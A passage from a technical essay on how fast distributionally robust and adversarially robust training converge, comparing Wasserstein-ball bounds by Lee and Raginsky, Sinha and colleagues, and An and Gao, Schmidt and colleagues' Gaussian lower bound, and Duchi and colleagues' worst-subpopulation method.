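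$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2n/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{L\Delta}{n}.$$

With $M=L=1$ on the ten-dimensional cube and a confidence level of 95 percent, this is 0.026 for 10,000 examples and 0.003 for a million. The dimension enters only through the diameter $\Delta=\sqrt{10}$, in a term that is already negligible. (A more careful argument also removes the logarithm of $n$.)

The Lipschitz condition serves to cap the multiplier $\lambda$, but at a positive radius a bounded loss is enough to do this. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ cannot exceed the worst-case risk, which is at most $M$, so $\lambda\le M/\varepsilon^p$. This cap is higher and requires a finer grid of multipliers, but the bound depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm. At order 1 with a radius of 0.01, the bound for 10,000 examples rises from 0.026 to 0.031. The bound therefore also covers classification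 error, which is discontinuous.

The boundedness assumption is harder to drop, because if the loss has very heavy tails under $P$, its sample average converges slowly even in one dimension. The duality does not speed up this convergence.

### A class of models

Training compares many models, so the error has to be small for all of them at once. If no model's estimated worst-case risk is off by more than $e$, the excess worst-case risk of the trained model is at most $2e$, because the estimate can be $e$ too low for the trained model and $e$ too high for the best one.

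The size of $e$ depends on the size of the class of penalized losses. The adversary's maximization adds little to that size. If two losses differ by at most $u$ everywhere in the data space, their penalized versions with the same penalty multiplier also differ by at most $u$, because changing a function by at most $u$ everywhere changes its maximum by at most $u$. So a grid of losses that approximates the original class everywhere, combined with a grid of multipliers, also approximates the penalized class.

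Take a class with $D$ parameters that lie in a ball of radius 1, and suppose that the loss changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of movement in the parameters. The error is then at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D\log(1+2\kappa n)+\log(2n/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{2+L\Delta}{n},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ up to the logarithm. The same argument for ordinary risk has $\log(2/\delta)$ in place of $\log(2n/\delta)$ and lacks the term $L\Delta/n$. The table compares the two with $M=L=\kappa=1$ on the ten-dimensional cube.

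| Models compared | Ordinary risk, $n=10{,}000$ | Worst-case risk, $n=10{,}000$ | Ordinary risk, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | Worst-case risk, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.0014 | 0.0030 |
| 10 parameters | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.0086 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 parameters | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

In effect the adversary adds one parameter to the class, the price.

Lee and Raginsky prove the bound for training in this form. They measure the size of the class by its entropy integral $\mathfrak{C}$, which adds up, over all levels of precision, how many models it takes to approximate the whole class. Their excess worst-case risk is at most

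$$\frac{48\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\Delta^p}{\sqrt n\;\varepsilon^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The middle term accounts for the search over prices. At order $p$ they show that the best price is at most $L/\varepsilon^{p-1}$. The reason is that the adversary gains at most $L$ per unit of distance, so at a higher price he would never move a point as far as $\varepsilon$, and would leave part of his budget unspent.

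At orders above 1, the middle term grows without bound as the radius shrinks, which looks wrong because at radius zero the problem is ordinary training. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) raised this objection against an early version of the bound, and added that the later version, which no longer depends on the radius, still fails to reduce to the usual bound at radius zero. I think the growth is an artefact, because the penalized losses always lie between 0 and $M$, so a higher cap on the penalty multiplier only makes the grid finer, which adds a logarithmic term. For radii below $n^{-1/2}$, the proof doesn't need to search over multipliers, because the worst-case risk lies between the ordinary risk and the ordinary risk plus $L\varepsilon$.

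The constants deserve a look as well. For a single artificial neuron with bounded weights, Lee and Raginsky's bound at order 1 grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is unremarkable. They also treat a much richer class, functions of bounded norm in the space generated by a Gaussian kernel, and again obtain a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. But the constant contains the factor

$$\Big(32+\frac{2560\,d\,r_0^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{(d+1)/2},$$

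where $r_0$ is the radius of the ball that holds the inputs and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. With ten inputs and $r_0=\sigma=1$, the whole constant is more than $10^{29}$, and the bound would fall below 1 only after something like $10^{59}$ examples. Formally this is a parametric rate. In practice the curse of dimensionality has moved from the exponent into the constant. (It is an upper bound with no lower bound beside it, so the method itself may do far better.)

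### When the class really does bring back the slow rate

At radius zero, the largest error over all losses with Lipschitz constant at most 1 equals $W_1(P_n,P)$, so it converges at the same slow rate.

That doesn't yet show that training must be slow, because training needs only one good model. (Over all non-negative Lipschitz losses, training would be trivial, since the loss that is zero everywhere is always best.) A variant of the earlier coin-flip argument shows that training must be slow for some classes of models. Cut the unit cube into $n$ cells with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$, and mark the centres of the left and right halves of each cell. In each cell, a model's loss is a quarter of a side length above some baseline at one marked point and equally far below it at the other. The loss returns to the baseline at the walls of each half, so its slope is at most 1. The class contains a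 model for every way of choosing which marked point in each cell has the higher loss.

In each cell, a coin flip decides which of the two marked points gets the population's mass of $1/n$. The best model has the low loss at that point in every cell. About 37 percent of the cells contain none of the $n$ training examples, so a learner can only guess there and is wrong in half of them on average. Averaged over the coin flips, the excess risk is therefore at least about $0.09\,n^{-1/d}$ for any training procedure.

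This carries over to a fixed radius at order 1 if we put half the population at a separate point, from which every model's loss rises with slope 1 over a distance of $2\varepsilon$. By moving this half outwards, the adversary can raise the risk by exactly $\varepsilon$, which is the most it can achieve. The worst-case risk is then the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ for every model, and the excess is the same as before, except that the constant drops to about 0.08. So for classes this rich, the slow rate has a matching lower bound at a fixed radius. But the same lower bound holds for ordinary training on the same class, so the adversary does not cause the slow rate.

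### Models that are not all smooth

Lee and Raginsky also relax the smoothness condition, requiring only that the class contain one model whose loss grows no faster than a multiple of the $p$-th power of the distance to some point. Such a model provides a benchmark for rejecting fragile ones. In their example, the safe model's loss is always 1, while the fragile model's loss jumps from 0 to 100 at the point 1, where the uniform training data end.

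With order 1 and a radius of 0.001, the adversary can move the top 4.5 percent of the true distribution's mass up to 1, which gives the fragile model a worst-case risk of 4.5. In a sample of at most 100 examples, the adversary needs to move only one percent of the mass up to 1 to raise the fragile model's risk to 1, and the radius allows it to move that mass by 0.1. Robust training therefore rejects the fragile model if any example lies above 0.9. It picks the wrong model in 35 percent of samples of 10 examples, but in only 0.5 percent of samples of 50.

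With a radius of 0.0001, an example has to lie above 0.99, and robust training still picks the wrong model in 60 percent of samples of 50. The mistake is less serious because the fragile model's worst-case risk is only 1.4. Lee and Raginsky describe the radius as a budget for exploring beyond the data, and their bound for this setting improves as the radius grows.

### When the radius itself has to be estimated

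Lee and Raginsky also consider how to choose the radius when a user has labelled data from one population and unlabelled data from another, but doesn't know how far apart the two are. They assume that an unknown transformation, such as sensor drift, has changed the inputs but not the labels. The distance between the two populations then depends only on the inputs, so the user can estimate it without labels and set the radius accordingly before training.

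This brings the slow rate back through the radius. At order 1 the recommended radius is the distance between the two samples plus an allowance of order $n^{-1/d}$ for each sample. Even the distance between the samples is much too large as an estimate of the distance between the populations. Suppose the two populations are identical and uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, and each sample has 10,000 examples. Every point of one sample must move at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other, an average distance of at least 0.33. The guarantee for the new population contains $2L$ times the radius, so it allows for an excess risk of at least $0.66L$ even though the population has not changed.

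Slow convergence is mostly unavoidable here when estimating the distance. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2022), in *Estimation of Wasserstein Distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, proved that without further structure no estimate does much better than the distance between the samples. But a user who knows the sensor well enough to name a plausible shift doesn't need to estimate the distance.

### Fixing the price instead of the radius

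Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the radius from training altogether. They choose a price $\lambda$ in advance and minimize the average penalized loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(\theta;z_i).$$

Statistically, this is ordinary training with a different loss. The transport penalty is fixed, so there is no extra parameter to optimize. The motive was mainly computational. When the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the objective used to find the worst place to move a data point has a single peak.

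A fixed price still gives guarantees for a fixed radius, because every price yields an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For every budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ at once,

$$R_\varepsilon(P,\theta)\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell_\lambda(\theta;z)]+\text{sampling error},$$

and the sampling error is the same for all budgets. Sinha and colleagues call this kind of bound a certificate of robustness, and they point out that it is tight at one particular budget, the one that the adversary actually spends on the training data at the chosen price.

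The data points −1, 1 and 2 with loss $z^2$ illustrate how tight the certificate is elsewhere. With a penalty multiplier of 3, the average penalized loss is 3, so the certificate is $3\rho+3$ before accounting for sampling error.

| Budget ρ | Certificate at price 3 | True worst-case risk around the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

At this penalty the adversary uses a budget of 0.5, where the certificate is exact; at other budgets it is loose but still valid. One limitation is that the user learns only after training which radius the model was trained for. Lee and Raginsky suggest running the method for a grid of penalties between 0 and $L/\varepsilon^{p-1}$ and keeping the one that suits the intended radius. The other limitation is the smoothness of the loss. Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness, because a large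 shift corresponds to a low penalty, at which the single peak may be lost.

### Bounds for very small shifts

*Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, by An and Gao, approximates the worst-case risk when the radius $\varepsilon$ is fixed but small, as it often is in attacks on image classifiers, where the change to each pixel is too small to see. For orders above 1 and smooth losses, the worst-case risk is roughly the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times an average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. This approximation holds around both the sample distribution and the population distribution, so the error in the worst-case risk splits into three parts: the error in the ordinary risk, $\varepsilon$ times the error in the average gradient size, and the error of the approximation itself.

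The second part is new and depends on how rich the class of gradient sizes is. This can differ from how rich the class of losses is, because two models may have almost the same loss everywhere and still differ in how steeply it changes around the data. An and Gao interpret this to mean that a class whose gradients vary in simple ways generalizes better under attack. Since this part is multiplied by $\varepsilon$, a tiny attack adds only a tiny amount to the ordinary bound.

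The third part doesn't depend on $n$. At order 2 with a smooth loss, it is of order $\varepsilon^2$. With a radius of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the bound therefore stops improving at about 0.01, which $n^{-1/2}$ reaches with 10,000 examples. At a radius of 0.01, it keeps improving until about 100 million examples. This floor comes from approximating the worst case by a gradient, and the bound through the dual formula doesn't have it. An and Gao's result is sharper for attacks that are small compared with the sampling error, but it gives little information about the larger shifts that Lee and Raginsky had in mind.

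### Whether robustness costs more data than ordinary learning

The bounds above suggest that it costs almost nothing, but upper bounds can't settle this. In several cases we can compare the errors directly.

If the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus a penalty that depends only on the model, the penalty is the same for the sample and the population. It cancels when the two risks are subtracted, so the sampling error at a fixed radius equals that of the ordinary risk. This happens for convex losses on an unbounded space when the Wasserstein distance has order 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* shows that it also happens for linear predictions of quantiles at every order, once the intercept is chosen optimally. At orders above 1, the robust model then has the same slopes as the penalized model but a shifted intercept.

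For linear regression with squared loss at order 2, the worst-case risk is $(\sqrt{R}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where $R$ is the ordinary risk. A small error in $R$ produces an error in the worst-case risk that is $1+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*/\sqrt R$ times as large, a constant factor that does not depend on $d$. If the root mean squared error is 1 and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ is 0.5, the factor is 1.5, and reaching the same absolute accuracy takes 2.25 times as much data.

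A fixed radius does reduce ordinary accuracy. Stefansson and colleagues bound the error of robust linear regression at the training inputs by the sum of a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ and one proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. They let the radius shrink with $n$ so that the bound vanishes. If the radius stays fixed, so does the bound, because the method then estimates a different model.

Robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose that examples can occur at 1,000 sites, and that the population is spread equally over an unknown 500 of them. Every model in the class is right at all 1,000 sites but wrong immediately beside 500 of them, and the class has a model for every possible choice of these weak spots. Ordinary learning needs no data, because every model is perfect when examples are not moved. But an adversary who can move each example slightly can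 make a model fail at any occupied site that is one of its weak spots. The best model has all its weak spots at empty sites, and the learner can find it only by discovering which sites are occupied. Even the best learner still has an error of 27 percent under attack after 500 examples, and 0.7 percent after 2,500.

The same example works with a million sites instead of 1,000, so there is no upper limit on how much harder robust learning can be than ordinary learning. This is consistent with the earlier bounds because they measure the size of a class by how much its losses differ anywhere in the data space, and by that measure the class in this example is huge. Lee and Raginsky chose the entropy integral for this reason. The more common measures depend only on the losses on the sample, where these models are identical.

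### The Gaussian example of 2018

The best-known lower bound for robust learning, from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018), concerns a much more natural problem. The examples in two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. Each coordinate carries a weak signal because its mean has typical size 1 while the standard deviation of its noise grows like $d^{1/4}$. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$.

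Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, with means of ±1 and a noise level of 5. For ordinary classification, a linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector has an error rate below one in 10,000, because the noise in the many coordinates largely cancels. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary nearly always defeats this classifier. It shifts each coordinate in whichever direction hurts the classifier, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Each shift gains the adversary $\varepsilon$ times the absolute size of the weight, including the part that is noise. Averaging ten labelled examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring the error under attack below 1 percent.

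With 100 million coordinates and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary classification, but the robust classifier now needs about 500. In general, the averaging method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learner with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has an error rate close to one half under attack, so no learner can reduce the requirement by more than about a factor of $\log d$.

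The required number of examples grows like $\sqrt d$. This is sometimes read as a curse of dimensionality, but a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ would make the number grow exponentially. The general bound for linear models would require more examples, on the order of the number of parameters, $d$. The gap between ordinary and robust learning arises because ordinary learning is exceptionally easy in this problem. An and Gao note that lower bounds of this kind usually rest on a stylized model of the data, and I wouldn't apply the factor $\sqrt d$ to other problems.

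Later work also showed that the extra examples don't need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) used a classifier trained on a few labelled examples to label many others, then trained a robust classifier on all of them. This works in the Gaussian problem because a classifier trained on a single example already labels the other 500 almost perfectly.

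### Linear classifiers and neural networks under attack

For any linear classifier, an adversary who can change every coordinate of an input by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin of every example by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For weight vectors of length at most 1, this adds at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(2\sqrt n)$ to the class's Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class can fit random noise. Since $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is the length of the largest change the adversary can make, the increase is comparable with the complexity without an adversary if that length is comparable with the length of the inputs.

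The question is less settled for neural networks. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) reports that earlier bounds on this complexity under attack grow with the depth and width of the network and with the diameter of the data. Chu finds this growth implausible because the network's Lipschitz constant already limits how much an attack can change the loss, and a larger network is not necessarily more fragile.

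Chu's own bound removes the dependence on depth, width and diameter, but replaces $n^{-1/2}$ with a transport budget of order $n^{-1/d}$. With a million examples, that factor is 0.25 for ten inputs, which may well beat a bound based on counting the weights if the network has ten million of them. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs it is 0.996, and a thousand times as much data would only reduce it to 0.993. This slow rate has no matching lower bound, and it can't be the true rate for a network with a fixed number of bounded weights, since the error is then also at most of order $\sqrt{D/n}$. The rate is slow because the bound compares whole distributions to avoid counting weights, which is worthwhile only when there are few inputs or very many weights.

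### Regression with perturbed inputs

In nonparametric regression, the class has no fixed number of parameters, and the rate is slow from the start. Suppose labels equal $g(x)$ plus noise, where $g$ is an unknown function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube with slope at most 1. The best rate an estimator can guarantee for its largest error over the cube, across all such functions, is of order $(\log n/n)^{1/(d+2)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes roughly 4,000 times as much data.

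Suppose an adversary can move each new input by up to $\varepsilon$ before the model sees it, while the label is still that of the original input. If the estimator's ordinary error is at most $e$, its error under attack is at most $e+\varepsilon$, because $g$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$ over that distance.

Neither term can be avoided. The adversary may choose not to move anything, so the ordinary lower bound still applies. And if $g(x)$ is simply the first coordinate, two inputs that are $2\varepsilon$ apart in that coordinate can both be moved to the point halfway between them. Their correct values differ by $2\varepsilon$, and a single prediction has to be off by at least $\varepsilon$ for one of them, even if the learner knows $g$ perfectly. The best guaranteed error under attack is therefore between half the sum and the whole sum of the two terms:

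$$\text{error under attack}\ \asymp\ \Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/(d+2)}+\varepsilon.$$

Ignoring constants, the statistical term is about 0.39 for a million examples in ten dimensions, so it matters more than an attack of size 0.1. This term depends on $d$ exactly as in ordinary regression, with a matching lower bound. The attack adds error that more data cannot reduce.

The comparison is less clear if we subtract that floor and ask how fast the excess over the best robust predictor shrinks. The squared error under attack is at most $(e+\varepsilon)^2$, which exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ by $2\varepsilon e+e^2$. Once $e$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the first term dominates, so the bound on the excess shrinks like $e$, whereas ordinary squared error shrinks like $e^2$. In ten dimensions, halving the bound would then take about 4,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times for ordinary squared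 error. This slower rate follows from the triangle inequality alone, and the two lower bounds above do not match it, so it may well come from the method of proof.

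## Training for every large subpopulation

With a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius, training converges slowly only if the class of models is very rich. When training instead protects large subpopulations, as in the work of Duchi and colleagues, the guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension $d$ grows, even for a linear model with a few coefficients.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Each example consists of covariates $x$, such as a patient's age and test results, and a label $y$. Because nobody may know who belongs to which group, Duchi and colleagues minimize the risk on the worst subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$:

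$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[\mu_\theta(X)],\qquad \mu_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,Y))\mid X=x].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains the covariate distribution of every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$, and $\mu_\theta$ is the conditional risk, the expected loss among cases with the same covariates. This is the marginal worst case because only the covariate distribution shifts, while the distribution of labels given the covariates stays the same.

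That assumption is reasonable if human annotators produce the label from $x$ alone. It is less reasonable when the task is to predict reoffending from the type of crime, because income and location also affect reoffending and may differ between groups who committed the same crimes.

The adversary multiplies the weight of each kind of case $x$ by a factor $w(x)$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and these factors must average to 1 over the population. It maximizes the risk by giving weight $1/\alpha$ to the share $\alpha$ of the population with the highest conditional risk and 0 to the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the conditional value at risk of $\mu_\theta$, which is the average of $\mu_\theta$ over that share.

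A formula with one extra number $\eta$ gives the same average. For any $\eta$ and any allowed weights,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\mu_\theta]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[w(\mu_\theta-\eta)]\ \le\ \eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[(\mu_\theta-\eta)_+],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The two sides are equal if $\eta$ is the level that the conditional risk exceeds for a share $\alpha$ of the population and the weights pick out exactly that share. The worst-case risk is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over $\eta$.

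The earlier model has a loss of 0.1 on 95 percent of people and 2 on the other 5 percent. Its worst-case risk is 2 when $\alpha$ is 5 percent. When $\alpha$ is 10 percent, the 10 percent of people with the highest losses include equal numbers from both groups, so the worst-case risk is 1.05. The formula gives the same value at $\eta=0.1$, since $0.1+10\times0.05\times1.9=1.05$.

### Why the joint worst case follows the noise

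A simpler method lets covariates and labels shift together, so the adversary can pick out individual examples instead of kinds of cases. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) analyses sets of this type. On a sample, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes, the joint worst case is the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of training points with the highest loss.

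The joint worst case is an upper bound on the marginal one. But an example can have a high loss either because the model is bad for that kind of case or because its label is unusual. Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression through the origin. In 85 percent of cases, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is $x$ plus standard normal noise. In the other 15 percent, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0 and the label is exactly $-x$. The model predicts $\theta x$, and the loss is the absolute error.

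The best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The next table is calculated from these formulas, with $\alpha$ at 15 percent.

| Slope | Chosen by | Marginal worst case | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | marginal training | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 0.66 | ordinary training | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.73 | joint training | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 1 | fitting only the majority | 1.16 | 1.89 |

Joint training favours the majority even more than ordinary training does. At its slope of 0.73, about 85 percent of the examples in the worst tail belong to the majority, and most are there because of noise that no slope can remove. The joint worst case is also a loose bound, at nearly twice the marginal one. (Duchi and colleagues describe the ordinary slope as 1 and the best slope for uniform performance as near 0. Their formulas give milder values, but the contrast between the methods holds.)

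With classification error, the joint method adds nothing. If a model misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the examples, its joint worst case is $e/\alpha$, or 1 if $e$ is larger than $\alpha$. As long as some model's error is below $\alpha$, minimizing this worst case is the same as minimizing the ordinary error.

### Estimating the conditional risk from repeated labels

The marginal worst case avoids this problem, but it depends on the conditional risk $\mu_\theta(x)$, which the data do not contain. Each example provides a single loss, a noisy draw around $\mu_\theta(x)$. If every patient has a unique set of covariates, there are no other draws at the same $x$ to average it with.

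Sometimes one can collect more labels for the same $x$, for example by asking several annotators to rate the same text. Duchi and colleagues analyse an estimate that uses $n$ covariate vectors with $m$ labels each and replaces the conditional risk with the average of the $m$ losses. For a model fixed in advance with losses between 0 and $M$, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\big(n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}\big),$$

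whatever the dimension. The second term appears because the formula keeps only the part of each average above $\eta$. Noise that pushes an average above $\eta$ counts in full, while noise that pushes one further below $\eta$ counts for nothing, so the estimate is too high on average. With $m=1$ it is the joint worst case.

For a total of $N$ labels, this bound on the error is smallest when $m=n=\sqrt N$, where it is of order $N^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels.

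### An adversary with smooth weights

Without repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues remove the conditional risk from the formula by bringing back the adversary's weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_\theta(X)-\eta)_+]=\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell(\theta;(X,Y))-\eta)\big],$$

where $h$ can be any function of the covariates with values between 0 and 1. Since $h$ does not depend on the label, the noise in the loss averages out for each $x$. The best $h$ is 1 where the conditional risk exceeds $\eta$ and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side contains only the observed loss, so one can replace the expectation with an average over the sample.

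On a sample without repeated covariates, this fails if $h$ is unrestricted, because the adversary can weight each example separately. It then picks every example with a loss above $\eta$, which again gives the joint worst case. The weights therefore have to be smooth, meaning that examples with similar covariates get similar weights. The adversary then cannot put a large weight on one noisy loss without doing the same for similar examples.

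But the ideal weights jump from 0 to 1, so a smooth function can't reproduce them exactly. Restricting $h$ to smooth functions weakens the adversary and gives a worst-case risk that may be too low. Duchi and colleagues instead make the adversary stronger, in a way that makes its best weights smooth. They replace the average excess over $\eta$ with a higher moment,

$$R_s(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_\theta(X)-\eta)_+^{\,s}\big]\Big)^{1/s}\Big\},\qquad 1<s\le2,$$

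which is never below the true worst-case risk. At $s=2$, the best weights are proportional to the excess $(\mu_\theta(x)-\eta)_+$, so they rise gradually from zero. If the conditional risk has a bounded slope, so do these weights. For smaller $s$, the weights are proportional to the excess to the power $s-1$ and satisfy a weaker condition called Hölder continuity, which bounds the difference between two weights by a constant times the distance to the power $s-1$. As $s$ approaches 1, they approach the original jump.

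Training against the stronger adversary also protects smaller groups. At $s=2$, the adversary may use any weights whose root mean square is at most $1/\alpha$. A subpopulation with share $\beta$ has weights with a root mean square of $1/\sqrt\beta$, so the criterion covers every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha^2$. If $\alpha$ is 10 percent, it protects groups as small as 1 percent. For other values of $s$, the smallest share covered is $\alpha^s$.

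### Sharing losses between neighbours

On the sample, the adversary chooses $n$ weights, and there is one smoothness constraint for each ordered pair of examples. Duality turns each constraint into a variable $B_{ij}\ge0$. At $s=2$, training minimizes, over $\theta$, $\eta$ and all the $B_{ij}$, the sum of $\eta$ and $1/\alpha$ times

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{b\,n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij}.$$

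Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $L$ bounds the slope of the conditional risk, and $b$ is a small cut-off. The best weights become very steep when the excess over $\eta$ is nearly zero everywhere, so the method stops tracking the excess below $b$.

Duchi and colleagues interpret $B_{ij}$ as a plan for transferring loss from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. If two examples have the same covariates and losses of 0 and 2, a transfer with no penalty gives both a loss of 1. The worst case is then computed from this average instead of the noisy individual losses. Transfers over long distances are penalized more, so losses stay high when a whole region has high losses.

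If $L$ is zero, transfers carry no penalty, so every loss becomes the overall average and the method reduces to ordinary training. If $L$ is very large, the penalty rules out transfers and the method becomes joint training. In practice, $L/b$ is a single setting that the user can choose on held-out data.

The method requires heavy computation because it has $n^2$ transfer variables. With 10,000 examples, it has 100 million, and Li and colleagues point out that a full gradient step requires solving a convex program of that size.

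The same approach can allow for some shift in the labels. Suppose an unrecorded variable, such as income, changes the conditional risk by at most $\delta$. Duchi and colleagues let each example's weight deviate from the smooth function by an amount that depends on $\delta$. In the sample formula, this adds a fixed penalty to every transfer, however close the two examples are. The method is marginal training when $\delta=0$ and approaches joint training as $\delta$ grows.

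### Where the slow rate comes from

The set of subpopulations contains only reweightings of the population, so it is not a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance appears only in the proof, as a way to compare the sample with the population.

For each smooth weight function $h$, the proof treats the product $h(x)(\ell(\theta;(x,y))-\eta)$ as a function of the whole example. The loss has a bounded slope and $h$ is Hölder continuous, so the product is also Hölder continuous. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population therefore bounds the difference between the product's sample and population averages, for all weight functions and all models at once. The transport cost here is the distance to the power $s-1$, and an example has $d+1$ dimensions, including the label. By the bounds of Fournier and Guillin, this Wasserstein distance shrinks like $n^{-(s-1)/(d+1)}$.

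The resulting theorem holds with high probability for losses that are bounded and have a bounded slope. It says that the trained model's risk on the worst subpopulation is at most

$$\min_\theta R_s(\theta)+\frac{b^{1/(s-1)}}{\alpha}+\frac{C_b}{\alpha}\,n^{-(s-1)/(d+1)},$$

where $C_b$ depends on the cut-off, the slopes and the range of the data. At $s=2$ and $d=10$, the last term shrinks like $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, call this "the standard nonparametric rate".

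A smaller $s$ brings the criterion closer to the true worst-case risk but slows the rate. The table shows this for the model with a loss of 2 on 5 percent of people. That model's true worst-case risk is 1.05 when $\alpha$ is 10 percent.

| $s$ | $R_s$ for this model | Exponent of $n$ at $d=10$ | Data needed to halve the last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | −0.091 | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | −0.045 | 4.2 million times |
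| 1.25 | 1.83 | −0.023 | 18 trillion times |
| towards 1 | towards 1.05 | towards 0 | no finite amount |

The theorem is also weaker than its rate suggests. It compares the trained model with the lowest value of $R_s$, which can lie well above the lowest achievable worst-case risk. The rate also assumes a fixed cut-off $b$, which leaves a term of $b/\alpha$ at $s=2$ that more data does not remove. The whole error vanishes only if $b$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but $C_b$ then increases like $1/b^2$. At $d=10$, the best compromise gives a rate of $n^{-1/33}$, so halving the error would take more than eight billion times as much data.

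Part of this slowness comes from the proof, which uses a Wasserstein distance over whole examples, including the label, although the adversary's weights depend only on the covariates. Counting the possible weight functions directly would give a rate of $n^{-(s-1)/d}$ in three or more dimensions, plus the usual term of order $n^{-1/2}$ for a model with a fixed number of parameters.

This also matters when only some covariates may shift. A user who wants an image classifier to work equally well in every part of the world might allow only location to shift. The problem then has $d=2$, and the direct count gives a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ at $s=2$. The Wasserstein proof treats all the other covariates as part of the label, so its rate doesn't improve.

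### The estimate is rarely too low

For a fixed model, Duchi and colleagues show that the sample criterion almost never falls far below $R_s$. Their proof uses the adversary's best weights for the population. For each $\eta$ these are a single function, so their average on the sample is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of its population value. The sample adversary can choose those weights or better ones, so the value it reaches is at least about as high as the population value. The argument requires the assumed slope $L$ to be large enough to allow the population's best weights.

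The error grows as the cut-off shrinks. At $s=2$, it is of order $n^{-1/2}/b$, and the cut-off can also leave out an excess of up to $b$. Setting $b=n^{-1/4}$ makes both terms of order $n^{-1/4}$, so the criterion is an upper bound up to an error of that order in any dimension.

The slow rate does occur, for example when a model's conditional risk is the same everywhere but label noise makes some losses higher than others. Neighbouring examples are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so at $s=2$ the smoothness condition allows their weights to differ by about that much. The adversary gives slightly more weight to the examples with higher losses, which raises the criterion by an amount of order $n^{-1/d}$.

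This doesn't have to harm the trained model, because the ranking of the models stays the same if the noise raises the criterion by a similar amount for every model. Duchi and colleagues suspect that the one-sided error explains why their method performs better in experiments than the theorem suggests.

### Simulations and real data

To test the rate, Duchi and colleagues raised the dimension of the toy regression by adding covariates that are uniform between −1 and 1 and do not affect the label. They chose uniform covariates because the empirical distribution then converges slowly in Wasserstein distance. They trained with $\alpha$ at 30 percent and measured the risk on the worst 5 percent.

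With 1 or 10 covariates, the method approached the best possible value fairly quickly, and it clearly beat ordinary and joint training with about 500 or more examples. With 50 covariates, it converged more slowly and did worse than joint training at the smallest sample size, 100, but it beat both above 1,000 examples. The theorem would not predict this, since $n^{-1/51}$ falls by only 4 percent between 100 and 1,000 examples.

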